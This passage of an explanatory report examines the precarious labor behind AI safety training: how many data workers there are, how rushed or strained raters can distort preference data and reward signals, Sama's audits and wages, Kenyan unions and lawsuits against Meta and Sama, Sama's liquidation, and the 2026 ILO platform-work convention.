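The second figure, a World Bank count of about 150 to 430 million workers, includes everyone who does online gig work. In a documentary trailer that Democracy Now! broadcast, Miceli cites a World Bank report for this range as a count of data workers. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* applies the same range to "data laborers". The survey for the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) asked people whether they had done short online tasks or jobs through a website or app in the past 12 months, and a translator or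 web designer could answer yes. Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, noted that the count covers freelancing as well as tiny tasks.

The range is so wide because the World Bank used two methods. It reached the lower figure, 154 million, by adding up registered users on gig platforms, estimating the number where platforms did not publish one, and correcting for people with several accounts. Only 52 to 60 million of these users were active. It extrapolated the upper figure, 435 million, from a survey in 17 countries with 7,015 complete responses, 956 of them from online gig workers. About 106 million of the 435 million do very little gig work. The survey results were fairly close to labor force data for Vietnam and the Philippines when the World Bank compared people whose main work was online gigs, but more than four times as high when it included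 occasional workers.

These figures don't show how many data workers there are. Casilli told Democracy Now! that he was "a bit suspicious" of the estimates, though he believes the workforce is growing. The count also omits employees of outsourcing firms such as Sama, because they don't get their work through a platform. Safety training can depend on precarious labor even if the workforce is small, since InstructGPT and the OpenAI project at Sama each took only a few dozen people.

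### Whether bad conditions make bad labels

Some critics separately claim that bad working conditions lead to less safe models, because people who are rushed, anxious or distressed make worse judgments. If this is true, developers have a selfish reason to improve conditions. How much harm the errors do depends on whether they are random or shared across workers.

Suppose that raters truly prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but that fatigue flips one label in five at random. The recorded rate is then:

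0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.90/0.10), about 2.2, to ln(0.74/0.26), about 1.05. A still gets the higher reward, but training would push the chat model towards A less strongly. At one setting of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, training in the ideal case multiplies the odds of A over B by 9 with clean labels and by less than 3 with the noisy ones. More labels of the same quality would make the 74% estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 90%.

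Errors that raters share can do more damage than independent ones because they can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose raters with enough time prefer a careful answer to a confident-sounding one in 60% of cases, but a quarter of all labels come from rushed raters who always pick the confident one. The careful answer then wins only 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, of the comparisons. Its reward advantage falls from about +0.4 to −0.2, so training favors the confident answer even though raters with enough time more often prefer the careful one.

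Smaller biases also matter if they recur. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) imagine that 20% of labels come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose one of two equally good answers. The recorded preference for that answer rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap between the two answers rises from 0 to 0.12. That gap is trivial for one pair of answers, but over a class of prompts it consistently rewards one style. Checking whether raters agree with each other will not remove a bias that the raters share.

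There is evidence for shared habits of this kind. Munir and colleagues cite studies in which workers in the Global South, afraid of not being paid, suppress their own view and guess what the client wants. They also report that selecting workers for speed and cost lowers quality, and that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialized data. This research connects how people are paid to the quality of their labels, but it covers data annotation in general. The finding about volunteers also suggests that higher pay alone might not help much if people still have to rush or please a client.

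Ghafouri and colleagues examined how consistently people rate similar items. They used two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When one person had rated two very similar items, the researchers counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. By that measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person scored the same exchange of hellos 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a reworded version of it.

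In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average harm ratings rose. A developer who treats all raters alike may therefore adopt a more permissive standard than the more consistent raters would set.

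The steadier raters are not necessarily right. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the pattern. The PluriHarms comparison also used only seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would produce a better reward model.

The results don't tie the errors to working conditions either. Raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little of the inconsistency, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. It is still unclear whether pay, fatigue or distress made anyone less consistent. If ordinary raters contradict themselves this often, better conditions would probably reduce the inconsistency but not eliminate it.

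Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk address distress among raters directly, but they offer only a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, with no data from raters. They suggest that people who work under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. A model trained on these ratings might then validate a user in crisis for too long before referring them for help. The strain could come from prompts about abuse or suicide, or carry over from earlier toxicity labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological harm comes from safety labeling and content moderation, and that direct evidence from preference rating is limited.

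Their most direct prediction is that the more disturbing material raters have seen, the more they like such answers. To test this, researchers would need to know who made each rating, when, and what that person had read before. Developers and their suppliers may have these records, but outsiders do not.

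## Who answers for the conditions, and what has been done

OpenAI denied setting quotas for the labeling project and told Perrigo that Sama managed the workers' pay and mental health care. Sama pointed to its other costs and the counseling it offered. Critics reply that the client sets the task, the price and the deadline, and that the contractor mostly passes the pressure on to the workers.

The contract terms that Perrigo reported don't fully support either position. At the contract rate of $12.50 an hour, Sama could probably have doubled the labelers' wages even with heavy overheads. Its late founder, Leila Janah, defended low pay differently. She said that paying much more than the going rate would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. That worry is reasonable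 for an employer of thousands, but raising pay for a few dozen labelers on one project could hardly have distorted Nairobi's labor market. The low wage was therefore largely Sama's decision, although OpenAI could have required a higher one in the contract.

It is harder to say who was responsible for the quota. If OpenAI paid by the hour, Sama earned no more when a labeler read 25 passages an hour than when they read ten. Sama would have had a reason to push for speed if it had promised a certain number of labels for the total fee, but Perrigo reports no such promise. It might also have wanted to impress a new client.

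Meta had more control over its moderators than OpenAI is known to have had over the labelers. According to Gebrekidan, Meta supplied both the software and the rules. But Meta's lawyers argue that it "was not and has never been" the employer of Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator at Sama who sued both Sama and Meta. Motaung's lawyers answer that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because Sama's employees used Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movement. On the evidence so far, the case for holding the client responsible is stronger against Meta than against OpenAI.

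### What companies promise and what an audit found

AI developers now say more about the people who rate answers, but outsiders can check little of what they say. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it uses data work platforms for preference ratings, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and works only with platforms that share its commitment to fair pay and safe workplaces. Anthropic named no platform, wage or auditor in that passage. The $16 hourly minimum that Anthropic gave AFP is more useful, because workers who know that Anthropic is the client can compare it with their payslips.

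The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, has published guidance in which it asks developers to pay data workers at least a local living wage, test tasks in a pilot, and give workers a way to ask questions. DeepMind, Google's laboratory, worked with the Partnership to apply the guidance and described the process in 2022. The guidance is voluntary, and workers cannot enforce it.

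Sama is one of the few contractors that has let outsiders assess it. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford, scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It began assessing Sama in 2023, at the company's invitation, and at first awarded no points. Sama then supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or commitments, which raised the score to five. Sama scored three in the follow-up, which was completed in October 2025.

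In 2023 Fairwork gave points for promises, but in 2025 it gave them only for existing policies and for promises that had led to improvements, so the lower score does not mean that conditions got worse. For seven of the 24 commitments, Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had followed through. Sama kept one point each for pay, conditions and contracts, and got none for management or representation. A missing point means that the researchers lacked sufficient evidence to award it, not that they proved a violation. Sama agreed to take part but did not let them visit its sites or survey the whole workforce, so they interviewed 32 current or recent workers, found partly through unions and social media.

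The follow-up also recorded 22 new changes or commitments. Interviewees had said that meetings, wellness sessions and the correction of rejected tasks could go unpaid, and Sama changed its overtime policy to count them. Its policy on workplace illness now covers mental health conditions caused by the work. In August 2025 it raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, nearly 50% more than the basic salary of the OpenAI labelers, before adjusting for inflation. Fairwork still did not accept this as a living wage, because Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependents.

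Sama now also uses an automated system to set daily targets from the team's average performance, which could work against the staff. This ties targets to what people can do in a day. But if the target is the average itself, many workers will miss it, and a team that speeds up to meet it will raise the next target.

The most consequential finding is that Sama now matches the length of a worker's contract to that of the client's project and offers no permanent contracts, even after several years of service. Project-length contracts are an improvement on the short rolling contracts Sama used before, but they leave a worker's job only about as secure as the client's interest in the project, and an audit of the contractor cannot change that.

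### Petitions and unions

Motaung tried to form a union at Sama soon after it recruited him in 2019, and Sama fired him. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company accused him of bullying and coercing colleagues, and of putting its relationship with Meta at "great risk". Whether or not the bullying claim is true, the second accusation shows that Sama feared losing Meta's business. A firm that fears losing its main client has a strong reason to resist a union, even when it could afford the union's demands.

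Workers organized on a larger scale in 2023. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that in May more than 150 people who moderated or labeled for Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, formed the African Content Moderators Union with help from an established Kenyan communications workers' union. In July four former workers on the OpenAI project, including Mathenge and Okinyi, petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate the conditions there and regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work.

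The union has also tried to find out who the clients are. With the Swiss nonprofit Personaldata.io, it mapped the flow of data from 39 African countries to subcontractors and on to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. Most of the subcontractors were in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, and only four were in Africa, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Workers need to know who the clients are before they can campaign to put pressure on them.

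Other groups have followed, including the Data Labelers Association in Kenya, and some of the plaintiffs against Sama and Meta have joined them. The Inquiry's community researchers took their findings to the European Parliament. A fund also enabled 11 stranded women to return home.

Kenya's government has instead favored the companies. A bill introduced in 2024 could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labor and human rights violations, according to Fairwork. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that thirty-five technology workers went to court to stop it. They say the president announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and that the majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in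 Ethiopia*, sees the same motive in a separate case about posts during the Tigray war, arguing that the government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

### The lawsuits against Meta and Sama

Motaung filed his case in Nairobi in May 2022. He alleges forced labor and human trafficking, on the grounds that misleading job advertisements drew people into moderation. He also alleges union busting and inadequate mental health care. He wants compensation for current and former Sama employees, an independent human rights audit, and the same health care and pay scale for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own staff. Sama denies the allegations.

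A second case began in March 2023, when Sama was giving up content moderation and Meta was moving the work to another contractor, Majorel. About 260 moderators in Nairobi were losing their jobs, and many sued over what they called a "sham" redundancy. They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama.

Meta first argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a company not based in Kenya. The labor court rejected this argument in Motaung's case in February 2023 and in the moderators' case that April. The court of appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases in September 2024. By then, the roughly 185 moderators in the second case were seeking $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

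The moderators' biggest success on responsibility came in June 2023, when Judge Byram Ongaya ruled that Facebook was their "true employer". Foxglove, a British legal group that supports the plaintiffs, reports this in *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) and believes the ruling was the first of its kind in the world. But the ruling was interim, meant to protect the moderators until a trial. It temporarily restored their jobs and ordered Meta to provide proper medical and psychiatric care, according to *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling*. In December 2023 the court found that Meta was not in contempt, as DW's *Kenya* reports.

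The outcome is still uncertain. A judge was due to rule in both cases on February 12, 2026, but postponed the decisions, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) briefly reported on April 27 that the labor court had ruled in favor of 187 former moderators. The report mentions no damages and no finding about who employed them, so the ruling could have been final or on a preliminary point. In November 2026, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) still described the legal fight as a test of whether Meta can disclaim responsibility for people it never formally employed. Thirty former moderators have also sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

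### Meta's withdrawal and the end of Sama

On April 16, 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, roughly a third of its Kenyan workforce, because Meta had ended a contract. Sama had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Its country lead, Annepeace Alwala, told TechCabal in *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* that client programs change and that Sama's priority was to support its employees. Booth (2026) reports that many of the laid-off workers worked on AI training. They got six days' notice, according to the Oversight Lab, which campaigns for fair regulation of technology in Africa.

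A month earlier, some Kenyan data workers had reportedly had to view footage from Meta's smart glasses in which wearers used the toilet or had sex. The website theslop-news.pages.dev, a weak source, quotes Meta as saying that it ended the work because Sama did not meet its standards. The labor rights group Equidem argues in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* that Meta walked away when it could have corrected the harms. The two explanations are compatible. Sama may well have fallen short, as its score of three out of ten suggests, but ending the contract did not help the people who had worked under those conditions.

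On November 9, 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down its operations and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors. Sama blamed the lawsuits, but it had also lost the Meta contract less than seven months earlier, which must have hurt its income.

If former workers win damages against Sama, its liquidation may leave little for them to collect, so their compensation could depend on whether the court also holds Meta liable. Ngugi reports that the Oversight Lab wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies, and tighter rules for the outsourcing industry. The Lab argues that workers are left pursuing a contractor while the company that benefited from their work is out of reach.

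These events also weaken the case for simply demanding that companies stop buying harmful work. The OpenAI labelers objected when Sama ended their project, because they needed the income. The moderators who sued in 2023 described serious psychological harm and still asked the court to save their jobs. The workers wanted to keep the jobs, but with proper care and better pay, and they get neither when a client leaves. Consent given under financial pressure does not make a dangerous job acceptable, but someone who ends the job for the workers' own good should at least ask them how they will support themselves.

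### What the proposed remedies would change

Purchasing standards could improve conditions fastest, because a client can write a wage floor, individual counseling and a limit on daily exposure into its next contract without waiting for a court. These terms would be affordable for safety labels. But a client might use its own standard as a reason to leave. To protect the workers, the contract would also have to give the supplier time to fix problems, and require the client to pay for a decent notice period and continued treatment if it left anyway.

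Unions can negotiate such terms in advance or reduce the harm afterwards. Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, also after Meta ended a moderation contract. The main unions there could not save the jobs, but they did agree a redundancy package. A smaller union has since asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of the workers had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

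A Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace, Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. The ruling helps most where an agreement already exists. Data workers would still need to get the client to negotiate, since the contractor can't promise that the work will continue.

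Making clients legally liable would deal most directly with the problem of contractors running out of money. It would also give companies like Meta a reason to check conditions before anyone sues. The main objection is that clients would move their work to countries without such a rule. This is a serious concern because clients have so many suppliers, and Kenya's politicians evidently share it. The risk would be smaller if many countries adopted similar rules.

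Ending the worst tasks would prevent the most harm per hour of work removed. Models can already do some of the reading, and developers can stop buying labels they don't need, but people still have to check the difficult cases. If developers remove tasks without offering other work at the same pay, the labelers lose income.

An international treaty now addresses part of this problem. On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labor standards, adopted its first convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it, according to the law firm Littler. The convention binds only states that ratify it. It takes effect a year after two states ratify it, according to The Express Tribune's *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at ILO* (2026), so it cannot bind any state before June 2027.

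The convention could make a real difference for people on Outlier or Remotasks because it covers online work and self-employed workers, as De Stefano (2026) explains in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. If an automated system closes someone's account or withholds their pay, they can ask for a review with appropriate human involvement, which the suspended Outlier worker in India would have needed. Platform workers may also withdraw from work that they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, takes this to include harmful content online. A platform could object that trauma builds up over months and that no single passage is an imminent danger. The convention is weaker on pay, since it guarantees the minimum wage only to employees and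 states need only consider extending it to the self-employed.

It is doubtful whether the ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) would cover employees of a firm like Sama. The convention defines a platform as an entity that organizes or facilitates paid work through digital technologies, "using automated decision-making systems". An outsourcing firm with offices, supervisors and monthly salaries looks like an ordinary employer. Still, Meta's software assigned posts to moderators, and Sama's system calculated daily targets, so a lawyer could argue that automated decisions organized the work. States may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers after consulting employers and unions. The convention gives a contractor's workers no claim against the client unless the client itself counts as a platform or an intermediary.
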